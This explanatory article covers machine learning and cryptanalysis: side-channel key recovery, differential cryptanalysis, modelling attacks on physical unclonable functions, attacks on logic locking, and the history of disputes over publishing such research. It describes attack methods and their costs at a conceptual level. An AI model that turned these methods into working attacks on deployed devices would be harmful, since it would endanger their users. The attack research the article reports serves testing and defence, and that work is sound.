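# Machine learning for attacking ciphers and secure chips: uses for defenders, uses for attackers, and the disputes over disclosure

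## How ciphers and devices are attacked, and why defenders attack them too

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret and to prove where it came from. It protects card payments, web traffic and data stored on phones. Designers can rarely prove that a cryptographic system is secure, so they and their colleagues test it by attacking it. Machine learning is now one of their tools. Researchers have trained neural networks to recover secret keys from the power a chip draws and to look for patterns in the output of ciphers. In 2026, large language models found new attacks on published schemes, mostly on their own.

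A laboratory can use an attack method to find a fault before a product goes on sale, and a thief can use the same method afterwards. A method or result that serves both protection and attack is called dual-use. Most of the disputes about this research, over who may publish what and when, arise from its dual use.

### Keys, ciphers and signatures

A key is a secret string of bits (zeros and ones). A symmetric cipher uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message, so both parties must have a copy. The most widely used symmetric cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2001. AES is a block cipher, meaning that it works on blocks of data of a fixed length. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, with the key selecting one permutation. Each key therefore pairs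 every possible input block with its own output block. Someone who has the key can reverse this pairing, which should look random to anyone else.

AES gets this effect by repeating a fairly simple step, called a round, that would be weak on its own. It uses 10, 12 or 14 rounds for keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, respectively. The cipher arranges the 128-bit block as a four-by-four grid of bytes (groups of eight bits). A round replaces each byte with another from a fixed table, shifts the rows by different amounts, mixes each column, and combines the result with a round key derived from the main key. One of the rounds omits one of these operations.

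Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without already sharing a secret key. Each user has a public key and a private key. Matthew Green's post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) explains that such a scheme needs a calculation that is fast in one direction and infeasible to reverse, except by one party who has a "trapdoor". RSA relies on this kind of calculation, since multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. A digital signature uses a key pair to prove where a message came from. The owner of the private key computes a value from the message, and anyone with the public key can check that value but not produce it. A web browser checks a signature to make sure it has reached the real site, then switches to a symmetric cipher for the traffic.

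Mathematicians have found only a few problems with a usable trapdoor. A large enough quantum computer would solve some of them, including the one behind RSA, so standards bodies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Many post-quantum schemes use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding a very short step from one point to another in such a grid is hard.

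### Flaws in the mathematics

Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in the mathematics of a cipher or signature scheme. A familiar example is the newspaper puzzle in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to assign the letters, far too many to try one by one, but people can solve the puzzle by hand because the scrambled text keeps the patterns of the original. The most common letter in the puzzle probably stands for E, and a one-letter word is probably A or I. A cipher can therefore be weak even if it has a huge number of possible keys.

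Cryptographers measure a scheme's security by the best known attack. NIST's glossary defines a scheme as having N bits of *security strength* if breaking it takes about 2ᴺ operations. Finding a 128-bit key by trying every possibility takes up to 2¹²⁸ trials, so a good cipher with a key of that length has about 128 bits of security. Each bit of security lost halves the attacker's work. NIST no longer considers 80 bits enough.

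The scale takes some getting used to. HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a NIST standard in 2026. In July of that year the AI company Anthropic published an attack on it, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) put the cost of recovering a key at one small size, HAWK-256, at 2³⁸ operations, where the earlier estimate had been 2⁶⁴. The difference is 26 bits, and 2²⁶ is 67,108,864, so the work fell by a factor of about 67 million. On an imaginary machine that performs a billion of these operations per second, 2⁶⁴ of them would take about 585 years and 2³⁸ would take less than five minutes. (The real attack runs for a few hours, presumably because each operation is a bigger piece of computing than that.)

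HAWK-256 is a practice target, though. The sizes proposed for use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, which remain impractical to attack (The Hacker News, 2026). But the attack roughly halves the bits of security, and going from 128 bits to 64 divides the work by 2⁶⁴.

Most losses of security are smaller and add up slowly. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein on the cr.yp.to blog, describes a 2010 proposal for lattices of dimension 256, which its designers expected to take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break. A series of papers each took a few bits off that estimate, and later designers of the same kind of scheme had to choose much larger lattices.

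Cryptanalysts usually cannot make progress against the full version of a widely used block cipher, so they attack a version with some of its repeated steps, or rounds, removed. This is called a reduced-round attack. One line of published attacks on AES-128 reaches 7 of the 10 rounds, but according to Cryptography Engineering, the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing. Nobody will ever do that, but cryptanalysts use these attacks to develop techniques that might one day extend to the full cipher, and to see how many rounds remain as a safety margin.

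That margin makes a cipher slower. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2020) estimates that Serpent, the runner-up in the contest that produced AES, needed 12 rounds to reach 128 bits of security against the attacks then known, but its designers had specified 32. The winner needed 8 rounds and had 10. NIST criticized Serpent only for its performance.

Some attacks don't find a key. A distinguisher, for example, is a test that tells a cipher's output from random data better than chance. It doesn't decrypt anything by itself, but if it works on a cipher whose output should look random, the cipher has failed to meet that requirement. Cryptanalysts also often use distinguishers to build key-recovery attacks.

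### Leaks from the device

A side-channel attack recovers a secret from what a device gives off while computing, such as power use, radio emission or timing. It can work even when the cipher's mathematics is sound. Suppose a combination lock has four dials of ten digits each, which gives 10,000 combinations, and clicks faintly whenever one dial reaches its right digit. A burglar who can hear the click needs at most 40 tries, ten for each dial. *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (Picek, 2025) describes an early case from 1965, when the British security service MI5 placed a microphone near a cipher machine at the Egyptian embassy and worked out the positions of its rotors from the sound.

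The power a chip's transistors draw can reveal information about the data they process. When one value replaces another in the chip's memory, the power draw depends on how many bits flip. Replacing 00000000 with 11111111 flips eight bits, but replacing it with 00000001 flips only one. A trace is one recording of the device's power use or emissions during one computation, and an attacker may collect thousands of them. The attacker can then work on one part of the key at a time. An AES-128 key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so attacking each byte separately leaves 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates to consider, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the whole key.

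A cipher's mathematical strength does not protect it from timing attacks. Bernstein points out that NIST and the designers of AES were wrong to describe it as not vulnerable to them, because on many processors the time a table lookup takes depends on the secret data. The resulting attacks work for any number of rounds. Newer schemes have also had this problem. According to the cr.yp.to blog, the reference software for ML-KEM, NIST's lattice-based standard for agreeing on keys, had gone through three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks by June 2026. Cryptographers tend to attribute such attacks to the software rather than the scheme, which is a reasonable distinction in research papers but doesn't help users whose keys have leaked.

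One of the main defences is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares. To split a secret bit into two shares, the chip chooses at random between two equally likely pairs: 0 and 0 or 1 and 1 if the bit is 0, and 0 and 1 or 1 and 0 if the bit is 1. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so neither reveals the secret on its own. The chip computes on the shares separately, which makes it slower and takes up more chip area, and an attacker has to combine two noisy signals from different moments in the trace.

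One way to find a key byte is to use machine learning to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. Its makers feed it examples with the correct labels, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match those labels. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs, for example, takes a new photograph and returns a probability for "cat" and another for "dog". For a key byte, the input is a trace, the labels are the 256 values a byte can take, and the program returns a probability for each.

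In a profiled attack, the attacker first trains a model on labelled examples from a device whose key is known, then targets another device of the same type. Needing a copy of the target is a serious requirement, but for an ordinary commercial chip the attacker may only have to buy one.

A single trace is mostly noise, and a classifier may do barely better than guessing on it. But every trace comes from the same key, so the attack can still work if the analyst adds up the evidence from hundreds or thousands of traces and sorts the candidate keys by total score. The true key's position in that list is called the key rank, and the attack has found the key when it ranks first.

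Plain statistics can do much of this, and did for years. Communications of the ACM's *Thwarting Side-Channel Attacks* explains what neural networks add. They combine information from scattered points in a trace, which is necessary to defeat masking. Convolutional networks, which were built to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, also cope well with the dummy operations that chip designers insert to misalign traces. But a constant shift in the signal level, which doesn't affect the older statistics, can disrupt these networks, and a badly trained network memorises its examples and fails on new traces.

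### Attack as the defender's test

In an 1883 treatise on military ciphers, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued against relying on a secret design. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that everything else should count as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later expressed the same principle as "the enemy knows the system". The principle is practical because secrets get out, and users can replace a stolen key in a moment but would have to replace every machine that uses a stolen design.

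Publishing the design also lets outsiders test it, and modern standards depend on this. In 1997 NIST asked the public to submit candidates for AES. Fifteen entered the contest, and within 12 months cryptanalysts had publicly broken five of them. Schneier, who took part in that contest and a later one, compared them in *NIST’s Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition* to demolition derbies, in which entrants spend a few years attacking each other's submissions. Secure chips are tested more privately. In a security evaluation, an accredited laboratory tests the chip before it is certified, which includes trying to extract the key.

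So attack research is the main evidence that defenders have. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI wrote in a joint statement that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them" (Anthropic, 2026), and Goldwasser (2026) makes the same case for stress-testing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. The two companies had an interest in saying so, since they were explaining why they had used their own models to look for flaws in such systems. But this is the standard view among cryptographers, and the record of the competitions supports it.

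How much trust a few years of survival should earn is another matter. Bernstein writes p(M) for the probability that someone publicly breaks a proposal within M months, and p(∞) for the probability that someone ever does. If a competition picks its winner at random from the proposals still standing after 36 months, the chance that the winner is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are broken in the first 36 months and 10 more by month 180. The probability that the winner is breakable is then at least 10/900, or a little over 1%.

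Those numbers were illustrative, and the real ones were worse. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) reviewed the 69 post-quantum schemes that entered NIST's first round in 2017. By November 2023, 33 had been broken. Of the 48 still unbroken after the first round, which lasted about a year, 12 were broken later. Of the 28 that NIST picked for the second round, 10 were broken. "Broken" here means that the smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128, so a larger version might have held. Some schemes failed completely, including SIKE, which had reached the fourth round when an attack broke it in an hour on a laptop.

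Surviving a year of public attack is thus fairly weak evidence that a cipher is secure, and surviving twenty, as AES has, is much better. Even then, "unbroken" means only that nobody has published a break. MD5, a function that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, came out in 1992, and researchers published a break 12 years later. The Flame malware, discovered in 2012, had exploited the weakness since at least 2010 with a variant of the attack that no researcher had published. In their joint statement of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but gave no details.

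Tests of devices are lopsided in the same way. Alric Althoff, an engineer at a company that makes tools for securing hardware, told Communications of the ACM that a successful attack proves a device vulnerable, while a failed one proves nothing. A laboratory whose attacks are weaker than a criminal's will pass chips it should fail. This is defenders' strongest reason to want the best attack available, and it means somebody has to develop that attack.

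Whoever finds a flaw must then decide whom to tell. They usually choose coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix the flaw, then publishing after an agreed delay. Anthropic sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026, and in late July it published the results and alerted NIST's public mailing list at the same time. This was a very easy case because no product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything.

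## Early disputes over publishing code-breaking research, 1977 to 2015

Until the 1970s, most advanced work on ciphers in the United States took place in secret at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Then banks and other companies began to need encryption, and university researchers began studying it and wanted to publish their work. Over the next four decades, governments and companies tried to stop or delay some of these publications with secrecy orders, export law, copyright law and a court injunction.

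### An attack kept secret from 1974 to 1990

The longest-lasting secret in these disputes was the reasoning behind the design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the predecessor of AES. An IBM team designed DES around 1974 with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The government published the full algorithm but not this reasoning, so many people suspected a hidden weakness. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had built DES to resist a powerful unpublished attack, and that explaining the design would have revealed the attack.

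The attack is called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then follows the difference through the cipher instead of the messages themselves. DES combines message bits with key bits using XOR (written ⊕), an operation that gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they don't. Both messages meet the same key bits k, so the key cancels out of the difference:

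(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Each round then passes the result through substitution tables, which turn some input differences into particular output differences unusually often. In one DES table, a certain input difference gives the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible input pairs, compared with 2 if the pairs were spread evenly over all 16 output differences.

The attacker strings likely differences together into a chain that runs through many rounds. If the two encrypted messages differ as the chain predicts, the attacker can start to deduce key bits. Each added round makes the chain less likely to hold. The best chain against DES holds for two rounds with probability 35/8,192, about 1 in 234, and it has to hold for 12 of the 16 rounds. The chance of that is (35/8,192)⁶, about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, and the attack needs about that many chosen messages. A machine encrypting a million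 of them per second would take about five years. The IBM team knew about this type of chain and had picked the tables to make it as unlikely as possible.

The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered the method independently, without any leak. They began working on it in 1988 and explained it publicly in 1990. IBM and the NSA had by then known about it for about 16 years, and Coppersmith published his account four years later.

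DES users were safe from the attack throughout this period, but users of other ciphers may not have been. Biham and Shamir applied the method to FEAL, LOKI, Khafre, Snefru and several other schemes in their 1993 book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. When they presented it at the Crypto '90 conference, it had already defeated FEAL-8, an eight-round cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and weakened versions of other ciphers, according to a post by Gilmore (1990). The designers of these schemes did not have this test, which IBM had used since 1974. The secrecy was partly intended to keep it from them, since Coppersmith says that disclosure would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography. It is not publicly known whether the NSA used the method to read anyone's messages.

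The suspicions about DES were partly right. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in a history for Stanford's alumni magazine, cites declassified documents showing that the NSA pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. So the NSA helped keep differential cryptanalysis secret, an attack that DES resisted, while making it easier to break DES by trying every key. The secret work also did not fully protect DES against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s and which needs less data than the differential attack. Coppersmith could not recall the team using the design rule that would have guarded against it best.

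### The 1977 letter and review by the NSA

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that papers on cryptography could violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which classed encryption devices as munitions. Even a talk to an audience that included foreigners could count as an export. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency disowned the letter, and Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own.

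The researchers at risk were mainly designing ciphers, not breaking them. They included Martin Hellman of Stanford, whose work had helped found public-key cryptography, and the MIT inventors of RSA. According to a 1980 report by a committee of the U.S. Congress, the NSA worried that foreign governments might learn that their ciphers were weak and adopt better ones, and that published work might resemble ciphers the U.S. government itself used.

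Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if a court disagreed. The lawyer advised against letting Hellman's two students speak, since Stanford could more easily defend an employee. Hellman gave their talks in October as planned, while they stood on stage with him. The MIT group stopped distributing its RSA paper while lawyers looked into the matter, then resumed, according to USACM (1994), the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery. By then *Scientific American* had described the scheme, and 7,000 people had written to MIT for a copy of the report. The government took no action against anyone.

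The government did use a different law in the spring of 1978. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date. Three Seattle engineers received a similar order for a voice scrambler. After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October.

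In a May 1978 memorandum, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that using export law to require a licence for cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it takes place. The memorandum did not bind the courts, and the rules stayed in force.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, first sought a law restricting cryptographic research, but the bill had no chance in Congress. At his request, the American Council on Education then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Diffie and Landau (2002) write that the NSA hoped the group would recommend legal restraints, though Whitfield Diffie was Hellman's co-author and hardly neutral. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had not sought security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary scheme.

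Under the scheme, authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return them promptly with any requests for changes, cuts or delays, and explain these as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, the author and journal could ignore the result. Davida, who sat on the study group, cast the only vote against the scheme. He argued that basic research was hard to distinguish from knowledge about actual systems, and that voluntary review could be a first step towards compulsory review.

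Accounts differ on how well the scheme worked. By late 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and the parties reached an agreement in both cases. But Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, argued that the scheme had failed because most researchers ignored it. Wallerstein puts the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 suggests that many researchers participated, though well short of all of them. USACM later reported that a few authors had held back papers at the NSA's request, but that researchers did not feel imposed upon. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) listed the scheme as still in effect, whereas Inman remembered it lasting about a decade before it "fell apart" as uses of cryptography multiplied. Both could be right if the scheme formally continued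 after most authors had stopped using it.

The scheme took little effort to run and was fairly harmless, but it probably could not have stopped an important paper. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" would slip through, since journals received papers at the same time as the agency's reviewers. The reviewers also had trouble recognizing important work. They had approved the grant application that funded RSA because, according to an internal NSA history, its wording was too general for them to notice the threat.

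Inman later said that the damage was smaller than he had feared because few foreign users adopted the new ciphers. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have been more interested in how soon researchers could make encryption available to protect companies and the government.

### Bernstein and the right to publish code

The constitutional question reached the courts through Daniel Bernstein, whose later work on cryptographic competitions appears above. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program that turned a hash function into a cipher. Export law restricted ciphers but not hash functions. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, and it said he did.

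Bernstein sued in 1995. In 1996 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in California, held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She then held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The government moved civilian encryption to a different set of export rules, and Patel ruled against those too. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed with her, two to one.

This victory was less complete than people often suggest. The appeals court soon agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and in doing so withdrew its opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules so that people could post encryption source code online if they notified the authorities. A court dismissed what was left of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. So he had waited about eight years for permission to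 post his code, and the best-known ruling in his favour is not a binding precedent. (In *Junger v. Daley*, in 2000, a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.)

### Threats from companies

By then companies had begun making threats of their own. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and electronics firms, invited the public to attack its watermarks, inaudible signals added to recordings to help control copying. Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues reported defeating all four watermarks in the challenge. They gave up the prize money because claiming it required signing a confidentiality agreement.

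In April 2001, Edward Felten's team was about to present a paper on defeating music copy protection at a conference in Pittsburgh. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), whose technology they had studied, warned them by letter that they could face legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against circumventing copy protection. They withdrew the paper. In June they asked a court to declare that they had a right to publish, and the recording industry answered that it had never intended to sue. They presented the paper that August, less than four months late. A judge then dismissed the case because there was no longer a live dispute, which left other researchers without a ruling to protect them.

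The car maker Volkswagen went further and obtained an injunction against publishing research by Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege. They had studied Megamos Crypto, a cipher used by chips in many car keys to authenticate the key before the car will start. The cipher has a 96-bit secret key, but they found that an attacker who had listened to a car key and its car communicating could recover the secret key with work equal to about 2⁴⁹ encryptions. They told the chip's manufacturer in late 2012, about nine months before they planned to publish.

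In June 2013 the High Court in London temporarily barred publication of the paper. The judge accepted that it was of real academic interest but gave more weight to the risk of car theft. The researchers had taken the algorithm from software available on the internet since 2009, and the judge thought this software probably had a murky origin. The researchers turned down an offer to publish without the sensitive details. The two sides eventually settled, and the paper appeared two years late, in August 2015, with one sentence removed.

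It is hard to say whether the delay protected drivers. Thieves had less information than the paper would have given them, but the software was still in circulation, and Volkswagen could not use an ordinary software update to fix cars already on the road. The owners of those cars were also less likely to learn that their keys were weak.

### Export controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict tools for "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a device's protections to extract data or take control. The members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They restricted the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

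Security researchers objected mainly to the last category because it threatened coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the manufacturer before publishing it. The manufacturer often can't understand and fix a flaw without an explanation of how to exploit it, and sending that explanation abroad could count as exporting technology and require a licence. But the controls did not cover information already in the public domain, so a researcher could be safer publishing a flaw than reporting it privately.

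The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, received hundreds of mostly critical comments, and withdrew it within months to rewrite it. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted exchanges of technology for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". Correcting the wording had taken four years, and the US rules did not take effect until 2022.

### How long secrecy lasted

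The 16-year delay in publishing differential cryptanalysis was by far the longest of these cases. The Felten paper was delayed by less than four months and the Megamos paper by two years. Unlike SDMI and Volkswagen, IBM and the NSA had the advantage that nobody outside knew there was anything to look for. In the later cases, the people who wanted to publish had made the discovery themselves, and everyone else learned from the dispute that it existed.

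These cases probably understate how long secrets usually last, since a secret that has never come out cannot appear in a history like this one. But the small size of the field helped keep the DES secret. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers in public cryptography in 1982, most of whom worked with one another. With so few people looking, an attack could go unpublished for a long time even if nobody outside the field was trying to suppress it.

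## Models that learn to imitate or unlock chips, from 2010

The designers of DES kept their best attack secret, but designers of newer hardware protections have mostly published theirs, and several have helped to break their own designs. Many of these attacks used machine learning. They cast doubt on a protection that gives each chip an identity and on another meant to stop a factory from copying a design. Similar methods have helped defenders search designs for malicious circuits.

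### Chips with their own answers

No two chips are alike, because variations in manufacturing make some paths through a chip slightly faster than others. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that uses these variations to identify the chip. It takes a string of bits, called a challenge, and returns an answer that depends on the individual chip. A bank could record a card's answers to a few thousand challenges before issuing it, then later send one of those challenges and check the answer. The card needs no stored key, and even its manufacturer cannot make a second card that gives the same answers.

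The simplest design is the arbiter PUF, in which two electrical signals race through a row of stages, usually 64 or 128. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals cross or stay parallel. An arbiter at the end outputs one bit depending on which signal arrives first. A 64-stage circuit has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, far too many to record.

But about 64 numbers are enough to describe the circuit. Let cᵢ be −1 if the signals cross at stage i and 1 if they don't, and let wᵢ be the difference in delay between the two paths at that stage. Each crossing swaps the signals, which turns a lead into a deficit. The answer is therefore the sign (1 or −1) of

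w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where xᵢ = cᵢ × cᵢ₊₁ × … × cₙ.

An attacker who knows the challenge can work out every x, so only the w's are secret. With two stages, the sum is w₁c₁c₂ + w₂c₂. Suppose the challenge (1, 1) gives the answer 1 and (−1, 1) gives −1. Then w₁ + w₂ is positive and w₂ − w₁ is negative. The other two challenges, (1, −1) and (−1, −1), give the sums −w₁ − w₂ and w₁ − w₂, so the attacker can predict that their answers are −1 and 1 without measuring any delay.

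A modelling attack does the same for a full-sized circuit. A program adjusts its estimates of the w's until they reproduce the recorded answers, and can then imitate the chip. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) tried this on the main published designs in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, including three more complex versions of the arbiter PUF. The XOR version runs several rows of stages in parallel and combines their output bits with XOR. The "lightweight" version also gives each row a differently scrambled challenge. In the feed-forward version, the state of the race partway through controls some of the later stages.

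| Design | Stages | Recorded answers | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 64 | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| Arbiter | 128 | 39,200 | 99.9% | 2.1 seconds |
| XOR, 4 rows | 64 | 12,000 | 99% | 3 min 42 s |
| XOR, 6 rows | 64 | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |
| XOR, 5 rows | 128 | 500,000 | 99% | 16 h 36 min |
| Lightweight, 5 rows | 128 | 1,000,000 | 99% | 267 days |
| Feed-forward, 8 loops | 128 | 50,000 | 99% | 3 h 15 min |

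These times are for a single processor core, so an attacker with many machines could shorten the longest ones. The feed-forward result was the best of 40 attempts, and the time given is for one attempt. A fifth design compares the speeds of two oscillators chosen by the challenge, and the team broke it with an ordinary sorting algorithm. For 1,024 oscillators, about 84,000 of the 523,776 possible comparisons were enough to predict 99% of the answers.

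A model with 95% accuracy is good enough to impersonate a chip, because a real 64-stage arbiter PUF changes about 5% of its own answers when the temperature shifts by 45°C. A bank would have to tolerate that many errors, so it would also accept the model.

All the answers in the 2010 study came from simulated circuits. To imitate the errors of real circuits, the team flipped 10% of the 200,000 training answers for a four-row, 128-stage XOR design, and its model still reached about 94% accuracy. A follow-up, *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, extended the attacks to data from real chips.

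### Redesigns and new attacks

Adding rows to the XOR design was the obvious defence, since training time rose steeply with each one, but it also made the chip less reliable. Every row sometimes gives a wrong answer, and a single error flips the combined output. If each row repeats its answer 95% of the time and errs independently, the combined output of eight rows repeats only about 72% of the time. In 2010, Rührmair and colleagues could not break a design with eight rows of 512 stages, which manufacturers could already build. They expected an intense contest between designers and attackers that would eventually settle on designs that resist the known attacks.

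Attackers then learned to exploit the errors. If a chip gives different answers to the same challenge, the race must have been close, which gives the attacker information about the delays. In 2015 Georg Becker used this information to break XOR designs with effort that grew only in proportion to the number of rows.

The Interpose PUF of 2019, a direct response to these attacks, feeds the output of one XOR arbiter PUF into the middle of the challenge for another, so the attacker never sees one of the second circuit's input bits. In *The Interpose PUF*, Nguyen, Sahoo and colleagues chose its dimensions by working out which known attack was strongest, and said they had proved it secure against "all known machine learning (ML) attacks".

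A new attack followed within a year, and three of the design's six inventors helped to develop it. *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues, 2020) modelled the two halves separately. Earlier attacks had handled up to four rows in each half, while this one handled eight with more than 95% accuracy, again on simulated data. The hardest cases needed 300 million to 750 million answers and one to eight weeks on an eight-core computer. A chip that answers a million challenges per second would produce that many answers in 5 to 12.5 minutes, but an eavesdropper on ordinary card payments would never collect them. Attacks based on unreliable answers later succeeded against the design too.

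Wisiol and colleagues also sketched why designers cannot hope for an absolute proof of security. Anyone who guesses a chip's delays can quickly check the guess against the recorded answers. A proof that no fast method can find the delays would therefore seem to settle P versus NP, as would a similar proof for a cipher. P versus NP asks whether every solution that is quick to check is also quick to find.

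Modelling attacks kept improving. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* reports that neural networks needed about a tenth as many answers as earlier attacks on several designs, including on real chips. In an earlier version of that study, Wisiol, Mursi and colleagues wrote that such attacks must become standard tools for testing PUFs. In *Active learning for fast and slow modeling attacks on Arbiter PUFs*, Dumoulin, Rao and Devroye (2023) chose challenges that made a chip easier or harder to learn. The easier ones could help a manufacturer measure its own chips or help an attacker imitate them, while the harder ones could slow down an eavesdropper.

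Designers now routinely run learning attacks on their own circuits before publishing. For example, *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) tested a new circuit against five common methods, including neural networks and decision trees, and concluded that it was effective for securing connected devices. Passing such tests is limited evidence of security. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* that attackers have to tailor a model to each design, so a new circuit may survive only because nobody has yet written the right model. One feed-forward variant proposed in 2020 resisted attack until 2024.

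Their alternative involves no training. They simulate more than a million chips of a given design, group those that give the same answers to some known challenges, and check whether the chips in each group also tend to agree on new ones. If they do, the known answers leak information about the rest. The Configurable Tristate PUF, which had no published break, showed a measurable leak after a single answer. Fei and colleagues conclude that it is not secure. That goes too far, because a slight statistical bias gives attackers a reason to keep trying but is not a working attack.

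The PUFs that have held up best against modelling do not output simple answers. When a chip is switched on, the cells of its SRAM, a common type of memory, settle at 0 or 1 in a pattern particular to that chip. The chip can turn this pattern into a secret key that it uses internally, so an attacker has no list of answers to learn from. Synopsys' *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* gives the vendor's own figure of over 1.5 billion devices using its version. Someone who can probe the chip or record its power use may still get the key.

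Another approach keeps the large set of challenges but uses a cryptographic problem to make the secret hard to learn from the answers. Wang, Xi and Orshansky (2019), in *Lattice PUF*, used a problem based on lattices and estimated that a successful learning attack would take 2¹²⁸ operations. Their own attacks did no better than guessing after training on a million answers. The design needs extra circuitry, mostly to correct errors in the chip's secret, and its security depends on the lattice problem staying hard.

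### Unlocking a locked design

Many chip companies have no factory and must send their complete designs to an outside manufacturer, which could make extra copies or steal the design. Logic locking is meant to prevent this. The designer adds gates (the small circuits that combine bits) controlled by a secret key, and the chip works correctly only after the designer loads the key into its protected memory.

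In the simplest scheme, an attacker who can see the type of each added gate can read its key bit. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0, and its opposite, XNOR, does so if the bit is 1. Designers used software to rearrange the surrounding circuit and hide this connection, but researchers trained models that inferred the key from the traces left behind.

Another attack, from 2015, used a working chip to eliminate wrong keys in large batches. Designers responded with "provably secure" locking, which makes the attack take exponentially many steps. One part of the added circuitry typically introduces errors, and another cancels them if the key is right.

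Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2020), in *GNNUnlock*, got around the proof by ignoring the key. They used a graph neural network, which learns from points and the connections between them, here gates and wires. After training on other circuits locked with the same scheme, it classified each gate as part of the original design or the lock, with 99.24% to 100% accuracy across the test sets. Simple rules fixed the remaining mistakes, for example by rejecting a supposed lock gate with no connection to the key. The team then deleted the lock and recovered the original design in all 564 test cases. Two earlier attacks had failed on all 192 cases with the hardest settings.

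The attacker in this study is a factory that can reconstruct the gates from the manufacturing files and knows which locking scheme the designer used. It doesn't need a working chip. The security proof was correct, but it covered only attacks that search for the key.

Other designers tried to leave nothing for a model to learn. One scheme inserted its key gates at random, but it reduced to ordinary XOR locking in circuits without inverters (gates that flip a bit). The designers of D-MUX made this kind of circuit one of two standard tests for new schemes, and D-MUX passes both. It uses multiplexers, which pass on one of two incoming wires depending on the key bit, and makes either wire equally likely to be the real one. When its designers attacked it with an existing neural-network method, they got about 50% of the key bits right, no better than guessing.

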